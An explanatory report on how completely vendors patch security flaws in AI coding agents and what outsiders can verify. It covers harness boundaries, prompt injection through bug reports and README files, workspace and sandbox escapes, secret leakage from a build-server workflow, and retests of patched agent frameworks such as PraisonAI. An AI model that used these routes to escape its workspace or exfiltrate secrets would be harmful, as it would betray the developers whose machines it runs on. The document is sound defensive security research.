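# Whether vendor patches for AI coding agent vulnerabilities are complete, and what outsiders can know about it

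## What a fix to a coding agent consists of, and how much of it outsiders can see

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "find out why this test fails", then reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own to carry it out. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are well-known examples. Because these programs read text that strangers can write and can run commands on a developer's machine, their security flaws matter, and vendors patch them regularly. After a patch, anyone who installs the new version can usually check that the reported attack no longer works. It is much harder to find out whether the vendor has removed every flaw of the same kind, especially for outsiders, meaning anyone without access to the vendor's private source code, tests, internal reports or servers. The difficulty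 depends on what the fix changed and where the changed code runs.

### The model, the harness and its boundaries

A coding agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns its output into commands, file edits and network requests, and applies the rules about which of them are allowed. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* also uses the term, and counts both Codex and Claude Code as coding harnesses.

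The model and the harness work in a loop. The model receives the request and writes text asking for an action, such as running the test suite. The harness checks the action against its rules, carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model can reach the disk and the network only through the harness. When no person checks each step, the harness is therefore the security boundary, as Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* puts it.

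The harness has several boundaries, each a place where it enforces a particular limit. Every boundary has an invariant, a rule that must hold whatever route a request takes, such as "no write outside the workspace". The most familiar boundary is command approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking and asks the user about other commands unless a rule already allows them. Recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode instead, where a second model, used as a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

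Workspace paths limit which files the agent may read or change. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools access anything outside the folder where the user started it. Anthropic describes this limit as a permission prompt and warns that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can. A sandbox is a stronger limit because the operating system blocks the access. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, Codex uses this kind of sandbox on the user's machine, typically limited to the current workspace, and keeps network access off by default.

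Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, that checks which domains a process may connect to. It argues that the file limit and the network limit each depend on the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private keys, and an agent that can write anywhere could break out of the sandbox and reach the network that way. So even a sound fix to one limit can fail if there is a hole in the other.

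Configuration files are a boundary because they change how the agent behaves. Some hold instructions that the model reads at the start of every session, while others grant permissions or name programs for the harness to start at fixed moments. Many sit in the project folder, where a malicious contribution can alter them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises teams in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to review changes to the instruction files as strictly as changes to their build pipeline. Folder trust guards some of the same files when a user opens the folder. Claude Code shows a dialog when a user starts it in an unfamiliar folder, and until the user accepts, it holds back some of what the project supplies, such as the project's list of allowed actions. Non-interactive runs, which scripts and build servers use, show no dialog.

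Hostile text usually reaches these boundaries through prompt injection. A language model reads the user's instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text, so it may follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in the material. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security study of eight coding agents, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker puts text into the prompt itself, from indirect injection, in which the attacker puts it in a web page or document that the agent reads later. OWASP's list of carriers for coding agents includes bug reports, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), README files, error messages and the output of connected tools. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security who attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories, told Help Net Security that prompt injection was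 "just the delivery mechanism" in every case and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness made trust decisions. A vendor can therefore respond by making the model harder to fool or by making the harness block what a fooled model tries to do.

### From private report to public notice

Anthropic is a convenient example because it publishes its rules for security researchers in some detail. A researcher who finds a flaw in Claude Code reports it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, in which vendors pay for reports of flaws. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bounty policy requires reproducible steps, a working demonstration and, except for chained flaws, one vulnerability per report. It also asks the researcher to tell nobody else until Anthropic confirms in writing. At this stage the vendor, HackerOne and the researcher know about the flaw, but the public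 does not. The reported trigger is the exact input or sequence the researcher used to demonstrate the flaw to the vendor.

The next step is triage. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the company acknowledges a report within three business days and then decides, at its sole discretion, whether a vulnerability exists. The researcher learns the decision, but what the engineers learned about the cause, including any neighbouring flaws they found, stays inside the company unless they decide to share it.

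A verdict of "duplicate" is particularly hard to interpret. Anthropic's bounty policy describes a remediation project for bypasses of Claude Code's command approval, from which the company expects "a more holistic fix". Until the project is done, Anthropic will probably close as duplicates any new reports of bypasses that the project will cover. A researcher who receives this verdict knows that Anthropic expects the project to fix the flaw along with others, but not which others or what the engineers think the common cause is.

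Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying issue, so the number of payments is a faint indication of how many causes the company counted. A report that leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation can earn $100. Meged, whom Anthropic paid over several rounds, thinks paying was right but sees a problem with tying each bounty to one specific bug, because a vendor can pay generously every time and still treat each bug as isolated.

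The vendor then fixes the flaw and releases the fix. If the product is closed, the public first sees the change in a new version, perhaps with a line in the release notes. Sometimes there is no notice at all, which makes it a silent fix. The vendor can choose to publish an advisory, which is its public notice of the flaw, and the flaw may receive a CVE, a number in the shared international catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, promises to credit researchers in public disclosures "to the extent we choose to make a public disclosure".

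Advisories and CVEs also correspond only loosely to flaws. Google published Meged's finding against Gemini CLI as part of an advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, with a severity of 10.0, the top of the standard scale. Rankiteo's *Anthropic*, an aggregator's summary and so weak evidence, reports that the only CVE for two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox names the underlying library and not Claude Code. If that is right, someone searching the CVE catalogue by product name could miss the CVE.

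### Three things "fixed" can mean

A fix can cover only the reported trigger, the whole boundary that the trigger crossed, or every boundary in the product with the same root cause.

Suppose an agent has the invariant "no write outside the workspace". Its file-editing tool enforces this by checking the spelling of the path and allowing the write if the path begins with the workspace folder's name. A researcher shows that such a path can still lead outside the workspace. The vendor adds a rule that rejects the notation the researcher used and ships a new version. The researcher runs a replay test, which tries the reported trigger again on the patched version, and the agent refuses. The vendor can truthfully call the flaw fixed at the first scope.

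The agent can still write outside the workspace. A folder inside the workspace may be a link to a folder outside it, and a path through that link looks as if it stays inside. This is an input variant, a different input that reaches the same faulty code. The agent can also write files by running a shell command, which bypasses the file-editing tool and its check. This is a sibling path, a different piece of code that can break the same invariant. A complete fix would enforce the invariant on every route, for instance by having the operating system refuse any write that lands outside the folder. That fix would also be structural, because it would change how the agent decides whether to allow a write, whereas the vendor's first patch only added another forbidden case.

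Even that repair would not address the third scope. The original flaw came from assuming that the spelling of a name shows what it refers to. The same agent's network boundary depends on that assumption too if the agent compares the text of a web address with its list of approved domains and another part of the program later interprets that text differently. The workspace fix would not correct this second flaw, which nobody has reported.

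A vulnerability class is all the flaws in a product that share one root cause or broken assumption, so its size depends on how broadly the cause is worded. If the cause is "the check overlooks one notation," the first patch may well have fixed the whole class, but if it is "the agent trusts spellings," the class includes flaws at several boundaries. A vendor and a researcher can therefore agree on every fact about the code and still disagree about whether the class is closed. A claim that a fix is complete means little until whoever makes it says how broadly they define the class.

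Meged's account of Anthropic's build-server workflow closely matches the invented example. He says each patch closed the specific hole he had reported and changed what counted as safe, and he used that change to decide where to look next. By the last round, he was recovering secrets through a channel that all the earlier fixes had left open. By his account, then, every patch worked at the first scope, but the underlying exposure remained. He does not call the patches lazy. He thinks a structural fix would check trust again at the point where a later stage uses a result, because a command that only reads a file is no longer harmless once its output goes to a public page. This is one researcher's description of his own work.

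### Where the fix lives

How much of a fix an outsider can check depends on where the vendor made the change. A single fix may include changes in several of the places below.

| Where the fix lives | What an outsider can inspect | What an outsider can rerun | What an outsider can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source library | The changed code and any public tests | The reported trigger and new tests of their own | Published versions, line by line |
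| Bundled or minified client | The shipped program, after reverse engineering | The reported trigger and variants, on their own machine | Old and new builds, if the old one is still available |
| Workflow file | The full text, if the repository is public | The workflow, in a test copy with their own settings | Every version in the repository's history |
| Vendor's server | Responses only | Requests to the live service, within the vendor's testing rules | Responses that someone recorded earlier |
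| Model or classifier | Its outputs and whatever description the vendor publishes | Repeated trials, which may give different results | Success rates before and after, if the old model still runs |
| Documentation | The full text | Nothing | Saved copies of earlier wording |

Claude Code has examples of most of the rows. Its sandbox runtime is open source, so anyone can read a change to it, though they must still confirm which version a given release of Claude Code contains. The main client is a compiled program, which Anthropic also bundles into its development kits, according to its *How the agent loop works*. (A minified client is also hard to read, because the vendor has compressed the source and removed names and comments.) Workflow files are short scripts that tell a build service when to start the agent, for instance when a stranger opens a pull request. In cloud sessions on Anthropic's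 machines, a proxy holds back the user's GitHub credentials and rejects certain changes to the repository. In auto mode, the classifier reviews actions while a probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results for suspicious content. Anthropic could change that probe without leaving any trace in the program on the user's disk.

The table includes a documentation row because a vendor can resolve a report by promising less. An earlier version of Anthropic's security page described writes as "strictly confined to the project scope" and called this a clear security boundary. The current page has the milder wording about a permission prompt. The published promise became narrower, but comparing the two versions does not show whether the code also changed or why Anthropic rewrote the passage. The bounty policy similarly limits what counts as a vulnerability. If a user lets Claude Code edit files automatically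 and other software then executes one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not count a vulnerability. A fix can only be complete relative to an invariant, so an outside observer has to know which invariant the vendor accepts before testing anything.

The study by Lee and colleagues gives a fair idea of the work involved. They examined eight agents, five of them open source. They watched each agent's traffic with its model through an intercepting proxy, then read the published code and used structural similarities to guide their reverse engineering of the closed agents. At least two agents ran partly on the vendor's servers, where the researchers could not analyse the implementation directly, so they observed its behaviour instead. This was the work of specialists looking for flaws, and showing by the same means that none remain would be even harder.

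### Which agents publish their source

Often only parts of a product are open source. OpenAI's *Open Source* page lists the Codex command-line tool and development kit as open source, but not the editor extension or the web version. GitHub Copilot's chat extension for the VS Code editor has been open source since 30 June 2025, according to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025). Copilot's command-line tool has a public repository that is probably too small to contain the product itself. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, recorded the repository in February 2026 as 190 kilobytes, mostly shell script. *AI Coding Agents*, an online overview, lists Cursor as proprietary and the smaller agent Aider as open source.

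Claude Code is closed source, as Tech Stackups notes in a comparison of nine tools. Its public GitHub repository, *Claude Code*, offers installation instructions, plugins and a place to report bugs, so readers may mistake it for the source code. Outsiders have seen the full source once, through a leak. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a routine update on 31 March 2026 included a debugging file that pointed to the full source, nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, and that copies spread on GitHub within hours. The leaked code dates from that day, so outsiders cannot use it to see how Anthropic has fixed anything since.

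Google has moved its consumer users from an open agent to a closed one. Lyalin and Mullen announced in *An important update* (2026) that Gemini CLI would stop serving individual subscribers and free users on 18 June 2026, while business licences and paid programming access would continue. Gemini CLI's source remains public under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to a post by Lyalin quoted in The Register's *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI*. The replacement, Antigravity CLI, is proprietary, and Pinggy's *Top 5 CLI coding agents in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still describes it as a closed-source binary. Google says the platform it belongs to includes "a powerful server-side harness". Outsiders could once read changes to the harness these consumers used line by line. They now have to take apart a compiled program, and can see only the responses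 from whatever runs on Google's servers.

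## Why a passed retest does not show that a vulnerability class is closed

A patched agent can pass the replay test even if the vendor has not closed the whole vulnerability class.

A claim that a fix is complete covers every route to a boundary. For the workspace boundary, it means that no request writes outside the workspace, whichever tool carries it and however it spells the path. A replay test tries only one request. A successful write disproves the claim, but a refusal rules out only one possible counterexample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on the statistics of software testing, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 statement that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...".

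*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) traces the asymmetry to the fact that security concerns the future. Anyone can see that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the failure may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither proves the password safe nor refutes someone who calls it unsafe. Similarly, no test can refute the claim that there must be another hole somewhere, so a researcher who makes this claim without showing a hole has given the vendor nothing to check.

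A passed replay test is still evidence, but mostly that the vendor did something. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 10% chance that the patch does nothing useful, a 45% chance that it blocks only the reported trigger and a 45% chance that it restores the invariant. Only a useless patch would fail the replay test, so a pass rules that out and raises the other two possibilities to 50% each. They remain equally likely because either patch would pass. If the code is deterministic, ten more people running the same test would not change those odds.

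### Two patches that pass the same test

In the earlier invented example, the agent's file-editing tool judged a path by its spelling, and the invariant here is "write only inside the workspace". Patch A rejects any path that contains the notation from the researcher's report. Patch B follows any links to find where the path leads and checks whether that destination is inside the workspace. Both patches block the reported trigger, so the researcher cannot tell from the replay test which one the vendor shipped, although some other requests would reveal the difference.

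| Request | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| The reported trigger | Refuses | Refuses |
| An ordinary write inside the workspace | Allows | Allows |
| A path that contains the reported notation but ends inside the workspace | Refuses | Allows |
| A path that leads outside through a linked folder | Allows | Refuses |
| A write outside the workspace by an approved shell command | Allows | Allows |

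The ordinary write is a control. If the file tool had stopped working altogether, the reported trigger would also fail, and without the control a tester could mistake that failure for a working patch.

An outsider can try the harmless path with the suspicious notation without attempting to break anything. If the agent refuses it, the patch probably checks how the path is spelled. The linked folder is an input variant, and a single write that gets through it shows that patch A is incomplete. The shell command is a sibling path that neither patch covers. Patch B is therefore a structural fix to the file tool but not a complete fix for the invariant, unless the vendor said beforehand that its promise covered only the file tool.

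Patch A blocks both too little and too much, as lists of forbidden cases typically do. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a defender who tries to stop attackers from running arbitrary code by forbidding certain system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The defender may forget some dangerous calls and may forbid others that ordinary programs need, and attackers can also run code in ways that don't depend on system calls. These problems arise because the defender has to translate a broad property into a concrete check, and an attacker can violate the property while satisfying the check.

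Patch B has a real counterpart in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) found that version 1.11.0 of CrewAI's file-writing tool joined the supplied file name to the target folder without checking where the resulting path led. Version 1.11.1 resolves both locations first and refuses to write the file if it would end up outside the folder. Garware's probe escaped the folder on the older version but not on the newer one. The probe was run only on Windows, and links and paths behave differently on other systems. The paper therefore reports "no violation observed" for the tested probe, version and configuration, and does not call this a proof of safety.

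Even on the route it covers, a patch like B can fail if it checks the destination before writing. Between the check and the write, another program might replace a folder with a link, so that the agent writes to a location it never checked. None of the requests in the table would reveal this flaw, because it depends on timing.

An outsider could add a timing test, and then others, but no finite list of tests can show by itself that the class is closed while untested routes remain. For any list, a programmer could write a patch that refuses the bad requests on it and allows everything else. Few vendors would do this deliberately, but engineers who add one rule per report can end up with a similar patch, which would pass every test built only from those reports. For example, Garware found that one release of PraisonAI, another agent framework, blocked the reported trigger while a second route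 still broke the same invariant.

### What a hundred clean probes establish

An outsider who cannot try every request can still try a large number and ask how much a clean record is worth. Suppose a tester draws *n* requests at random from some large collection, each independently of the others, and the patched agent handles all of them correctly. Let *p* be the fraction of draws that would break the invariant. Each draw then misses the faulty requests with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* draws miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

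(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is 2.95% for 100 clean probes and 0.30% for 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember 3/*n* as a shortcut for this bound. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and recommend it for *n* above 30, though they note that even at *n* = 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. They were worried about surgeons who reported a short series of operations without a disaster and concluded that the technique was safe.

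With *n* = 1 the exact formula gives 95%, so a single clean probe is compatible with an agent that mishandles nearly everything in the collection. A replay test is even weaker evidence, because it uses the reported trigger, which the vendor certainly knew about when it wrote the patch, instead of a request drawn at random.

The bound also assumes that the probes are independent. If a single rule blocks a hundred respellings of one notation, they amount to roughly one probe, and a tester who counts them as a hundred will report a bound that is far too low.

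The larger problem is that the 2.95% bound limits how often requests drawn in the same way would break the invariant, not the probability that a flaw exists. If one request in 10,000 gets outside the workspace, the invariant is false and the fix is incomplete, but a hundred random probes would still all pass about 99% of the time.

The rate is the right thing for surgeons to measure because patients do not go looking for the complication, but attackers do look for the requests a patch misses. They can compare the old version with the new one, see which case the vendor handled, and start with similar cases, much as Meged did with Anthropic's build-server workflow. In ordinary deterministic code, a request that works once will work every time under the same conditions, so an attacker who has found the one bad request in 10,000 can keep sending it, however rare it was in the tester's collection.

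The zero-failure bound is still useful for accidents. Randomly sampling ordinary work is a sensible way to estimate how often an agent working for honest users writes a file in the wrong place. Rates also matter where a model makes the decision, because the same attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. But a low failure rate in random tests is weak evidence that no deliberate attack can get past a fixed rule in the harness.

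### Estimating what the tests have not yet shown

Testers usually see which path each request takes through the program, as well as whether the test passes. If new paths keep turning up, the tests have not yet reached everything. Researchers can estimate how much has been missed in fuzzing, which means running a program on very large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for faults. Böhme's 2018 paper does this with the Good–Turing estimate, a method borrowed from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how much a sample of insects has missed.

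To estimate the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour, the tester divides the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once, called singletons, by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests of a patched agent produced four singletons, the estimate is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. At that rate the tester can expect to run about 250 more tests before seeing another new behaviour.

The number of singletons gives an estimate of how likely the next test is to show a new behaviour. If a tester sets aside one of the thousand tests at random, its behaviour is missing from the other 999 only if that test is one of the four singletons, which has a chance of 4 in 1,000. The test set aside stands in for the next test, which nobody has run yet.

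The Good–Turing estimate matters for security because a first violation of the invariant would be a new behaviour, provided the tester classifies behaviours finely enough to notice it. If none of the 1,000 tests broke the invariant, the chance that the next one does is no higher than the chance that it shows anything new. The estimate helps check how much of the program's behaviour the tests have covered, but it does not give a tighter limit than the zero-failure bound, which is 0.30% for the same 1,000 tests. With 400 singletons, that bound would still be 0.30%, but the Good–Turing estimate would be 40%, showing that the tests had missed much of the program's behaviour.

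The 0.4% is also only an estimate, without the 95% confidence attached to the other figure. Böhme cites a mathematical guarantee that its mean squared error is below 1/*n* for *n* tests. With 1,000 tests, the typical error could be up to about three percentage points, much larger than the estimate. The actual error may well be smaller, but the method is best suited to the much larger samples that fuzzers produce.

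In Böhme's main example, the fuzzer AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, which puts the estimated chance that the next input finds a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had seen 95 paths exactly once, and the estimate fell to about 8 in ten million. By the end of the week AFL had tried 973 million inputs without a crash and had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths. This is good evidence that running AFL for longer would have found little more, but it is not evidence about inputs that AFL cannot generate, and the estimate of 5,408 includes only paths that this fuzzer could reach.

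That restriction matters for coding agents. A program that generates thousands of path spellings for the file tool will never try a shell command, so it cannot find the sibling path through the shell, however long it runs. The estimate depends equally on what the tester's detector can register. A detector that checks only for new files outside the workspace will miss a change to an existing file there.

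The estimate also assumes that each behaviour has a fixed chance of appearing in every test. This assumption fails when testers follow up promising results, or when modern fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and vary them further. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the true risk in such cases. An engineer who stops testing when the estimated risk reaches a target may need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk is that low. Human researchers probing a patched agent nearly always choose tests based on earlier results, so the simple formula will tend to make the patch look better tested than it is.

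The estimate can also be too high. The simple version assumes that each test shows one behaviour, but a single run of a program may reach many pieces of new code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented program in which the 100th test reaches a long, rarely used branch. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the "probability" rises from 0.04 to 10.21. In such cases the formula gives the expected number of new items per test, which can exceed 1. Lee and Böhme correct for this by counting the tests that contain at least one singleton. In the example, 3 of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 0.03.

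Finally, the same input must always lead to the same behaviour. An agent with a language model in the loop does not meet this condition, because the model may output different actions on different runs. A tester can avoid this problem by sending fixed requests straight to the harness, without the model. The results then apply only to the harness, which is what matters for a rule such as "write only inside the workspace".

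### What access to the source would add

All of this concerns people who can only test the agent from the outside. A vendor might reply that its own engineers have the source code and that the invariant is narrow, so they can check every route instead of sampling a few.

This reply is correct within limits. A tester who can run every case does not have to generalize from one. If an agent has four permission modes and five kinds of action, and nothing else affects the decision, there are only 20 combinations to try, and 20 correct answers show that this version handles them all correctly. Nobody can test every possible file path, but an engineer can reason about them. The engineer lists every place in the harness that writes to the disk, confirms that each one goes through a single checking function, and shows that the function refuses every destination outside the workspace. That would support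 a claim about all paths, which no number of random probes can do. It would also be much easier for a fix like patch B, with a single check on the real destination, than for an agent whose rules were added one report at a time.

Such a review has to go beyond the function that the advisory mentions. Garware examined a supposed fix in LlamaIndex, another framework, and found that the function in question was byte-for-byte identical before and after. The patch could still have been effective, because the vendor might have changed a caller, a helper or the packaging, and Garware left the case unresolved. Even a much improved function does not make the fix complete if another part of the harness writes files without calling it.

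Formal proof goes further than review because a computer checks every step of the reasoning. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its verification paper, *seL4*, describes a machine-checked proof that the C code meets an abstract specification. According to the seL4 project, the proofs also imply that the kernel is free of several classes of common errors, including buffer overflows and memory leaks. Formal proof can therefore show that a vulnerability class is closed, but seL4 needed about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, by Böhme's count in the 2024 paper.

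The same project also shows the limits of proof. Researchers proved that seL4 keeps secrets confidential, but four years later Spectre, an attack on how processors run code ahead of time, showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in timing. The proof contained no mistake, but as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains, its conclusion holds only for the channels in its hardware model, and timing is not one of them. Böhme describes a proof as a guarantee that certain properties hold within a given model of the system if certain assumptions are met. Herley notes that any formal proof of security starts with assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do.

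A proof that a coding agent never writes outside its workspace would need similar assumptions. It might assume that the operating system resolves links as the model describes and that no other program changes a folder between the check and the write. It would also cover only the code that the engineers had modelled, which may differ from the program that users run. In 2017 a thief took $31 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw in the implementation of a formally verified protocol, as Böhme recounts in the 2018 paper.

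The property being checked may also be the wrong one. Böhme's example is the image-cropping tool that Google introduced with Android 9. It marked part of a picture as cropped but left the data in the file, so people who shared a cropped picture could reveal what they thought they had removed. A proof that the tool displayed the right part of the image would not have caught this, because nobody had specified that the cropped data must be deleted. Similarly, a coding agent can satisfy the property "write only inside the workspace" while an attacker changes a configuration file there that later causes the harness to start a program. That property also doesn't restrict network access, so the agent could still send the user's files to a stranger.

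Settings and platforms limit the claim further. The seL4 project warns that not all of its proved properties are available on all platforms and configurations. A coding agent may run on Windows, macOS or Linux, with or without a sandbox, and may have access to third-party tools and extra folders the user has approved. A vendor's proof of the invariant for one default configuration does not cover users who have changed their settings.

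A later release of a coding agent can also add a tool that creates a new route to the disk, which a review of the previous version could not have included. The seL4 developers had to do new proof work for both a new scheduler and a multi-core version, as Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes. Machine-checked proofs help because the vendor can rerun them on every release and see where they fail. To rely on them, an outsider would still need to know that the vendor had rerun them for the version the outsider uses, and which settings the proofs assumed.

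## Experiments that retest patched versions by a second route

A retest is much more informative when the tester also tries a second route to the same boundary on the same version. If the reported trigger fails but the second route still breaks the invariant, the fix is incomplete. Garware made this comparison in November 2026 on open-source agent frameworks, which are libraries developers use to build their own agents. Anyone can read the code of these frameworks, but the results do not directly cover finished products such as Claude Code or Cursor.

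### Two probes, three verdicts and a control

The first probe replays the reported trigger along the path the CVE describes. The second uses a sibling path, which Garware chose by reading the fix and looking in the source for another function that reaches the same boundary. Rewording the trigger instead would usually have tested only an input variant. The probes are harmless. One kind tries to leave a marker file outside the permitted folder, and another checks whether a dangerous function can be reached but does not call it.

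Each run ends in a verdict of violation, no violation observed, or inconclusive. A run counts as "no violation observed" only if a positive control succeeds in the same run. The control is an authorised action at the same boundary, like the ordinary write in the example of the two patches. It catches tools that now reject every request, as well as faults in the test itself, such as a package that did not install properly or a renamed function. Each path needs its own control, since a success on one path does not show that the probe reached the other.

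Under this rule, a run is inconclusive when the control fails, even if the tester saw the invariant break, so the results can omit a real violation. Garware accepts this to avoid false all-clears.

Garware also checked the test program itself in fourteen scenarios with known right answers, and it gave the right answer in all of them. Two scenarios had no faults, one with a vulnerable version and one with a patched version. Ten contained a fault, such as a failing control, a missing function, a crashed process or the wrong package version, and the program reported all ten as inconclusive. The last two began with a marker file left over from an earlier run, which could be mistaken for a new violation. To prevent this, the program puts a new token into the marker on every run and ignores any other token. It reported no violation where the patch blocked the path, and a violation where the vulnerable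 code overwrote the old marker. When Garware tried a marker with a fixed name on Agno, another framework, the test reported a false violation. The fourteen scenarios cover only the faults that Garware thought to include.

### The leftover path in PraisonAI

PraisonAI can load extra tools from a Python file in the folder where someone starts it. The original flaw, CVE-2026-40287, came from assuming that any such file belongs to the operator. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-40287*, a record in an open vulnerability database, PraisonAI ran the file at startup without validating it or asking the user. An attacker who could place a file in a shared or cloned project could therefore run code on the machine. The developers added an opt-in setting, and PraisonAI should now run local tool code only if the operator has turned that setting on.

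The developers added this guard to the loader named in the report and to one other file, but missed a third place that loads the same kind of file, the loader for templates that override tools. Garware replayed the reported trigger on the first loader and used the template loader as the sibling path, with the setting off.

| PraisonAI version | Replay of the reported trigger | Sibling path |
|---|---|---|
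| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

In version 4.6.31, a tester who only replayed the trigger would have concluded that the boundary was fixed, but the template loader still ran the planted file. As a control, Garware turned the setting on, and both loaders ran the file. This shows that the probes could reach the loaders that gave clean results.

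By then, the remaining flaw already had its own CVE. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026), a copy of the public record, shows that GitHub reserved the number on 5 May 2026 and published the record on 8 May. GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-xcmw-grxf-wjhj* (2026) reproduces, came out on 6 May. Its title calls the flaw a "patch bypass" of the earlier CVE, and the advisory lists the severity as 8.4 out of 10. With the new CVE, users got a separate warning and fixed version, 4.6.32, for code that the first fix had left vulnerable.

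The second CVE independently supports the view that the leftover was a real vulnerability. It also means the bypass was public before Garware measured it. The experiment shows that a second probe detects a known incomplete fix that replay misses, but not how often the method would find an unknown one.

The experiment also did not test the whole attack described in the advisory. Garware planted the file and called the loaders directly, whereas in the record that Lutra Security reproduces, a request from another machine reaches the template loader.

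Garware mentions another sibling path in PraisonAI that is publicly documented and still unfixed, so the clean row for 4.6.32 does not mean that the vulnerability class is closed. Garware did not build a probe for this path because examining an unpatched path would have to follow coordinated disclosure, in which researchers work with the developers before publishing. If the class is "PraisonAI loads local tool code without permission", the two clean verdicts cover only two of its routes.

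PraisonAI had another incomplete fix, which Garware did not test. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47394*, an advisory had named four vulnerable handlers, the functions that answer particular requests. The developers added a path check to three of them. They left the fourth unchanged, along with two neighbouring handlers that had the same pattern but were not in the advisory. The fix was incomplete until version 4.6.40. A tester could have found the fourth handler from the advisory alone, but would have needed the source code to find its neighbours.

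### Five measurements before and after a fix

Garware's other five measurements compare a vulnerable release with a later one, using variants of the published trigger. These variants differ somewhat from the original input, for instance by using an absolute path or a second action, but they run through the same faulty code. They can therefore show that a fix covers more than one exact input, but not whether the vendor missed the same flaw in a related code path.

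| Framework and part | Invariant | Violation at | No violation observed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, file tools | Reads and writes stay inside the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
| Langroid, expression evaluator | An expression cannot reach Python's dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, tool dispatch | Only an authorised sender can start a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools | Reads stay inside the base folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
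| CrewAI, file writer | Writes stay inside the target folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

Every positive control passed. For Langroid's evaluator and dispatch, Garware also sent a complete message through the framework's normal parser and got the same verdicts, so an attacker's message can reach the patched code. The three file measurements are weaker evidence of this, because Garware called those tools directly, and only on Windows.

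The evaluator's results also show how much a verdict can depend on which setting the vendor promised to protect. Langroid has a default mode and a documented, more permissive trusted mode. Two earlier advisories led to fixes in the default mode. The probe reached the built-in functions when Garware ran it in trusted mode on two older releases, 0.59.31 and 0.59.32. Garware does not count these results as incomplete fixes, because the developers did not treat that behaviour in trusted mode as a vulnerability until CVE-2026-54769, the flaw in the table. Someone who defined the class as "an expression reaches dangerous functions in any mode" would count the older fixes as incomplete on the same test results.

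The sample cannot be used to estimate how common incomplete fixes are. Garware picked the frameworks by hand, looking for a CVE from 2025 or 2026, a flaw that could be run offline, and two versions to compare. Only PraisonAI had a sibling path with its own CVE, so the central finding rests on one divergence. Garware discovered one of the Langroid flaws, in the file tools, and used it only for calibration.

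Garware also did all the work alone, with AI assistance. He obtained the PraisonAI verdicts on both Windows and Linux, so a quirk of one system is less likely to explain them, but nobody else has reproduced them. The test code is available only on request. The PraisonAI result is still fairly credible because the maintainers' later fix and the second CVE are both consistent with it. The other five have less outside support, which comes mainly from the advisories and the code changes.

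### When the listed version is wrong

A retest also depends on having the right versions, and public records can be wrong about which release contains a fix. OSV lists the original PraisonAI flaw as fixed in 4.5.139, and NVD's *CVE-2026-40287 Detail*, the US government's record, lists 4.5.138 and earlier as vulnerable. But Garware opened the packages that PraisonAI had distributed and found no guard in the reported loader until 4.5.140. In the replay test, the reported trigger still worked on 4.5.139.

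Anyone who upgraded to exactly the listed version was therefore still exposed to the original attack. A tester who assumed 4.5.139 was the patched version would have wrongly concluded that the guard did not work, when that release did not contain it.

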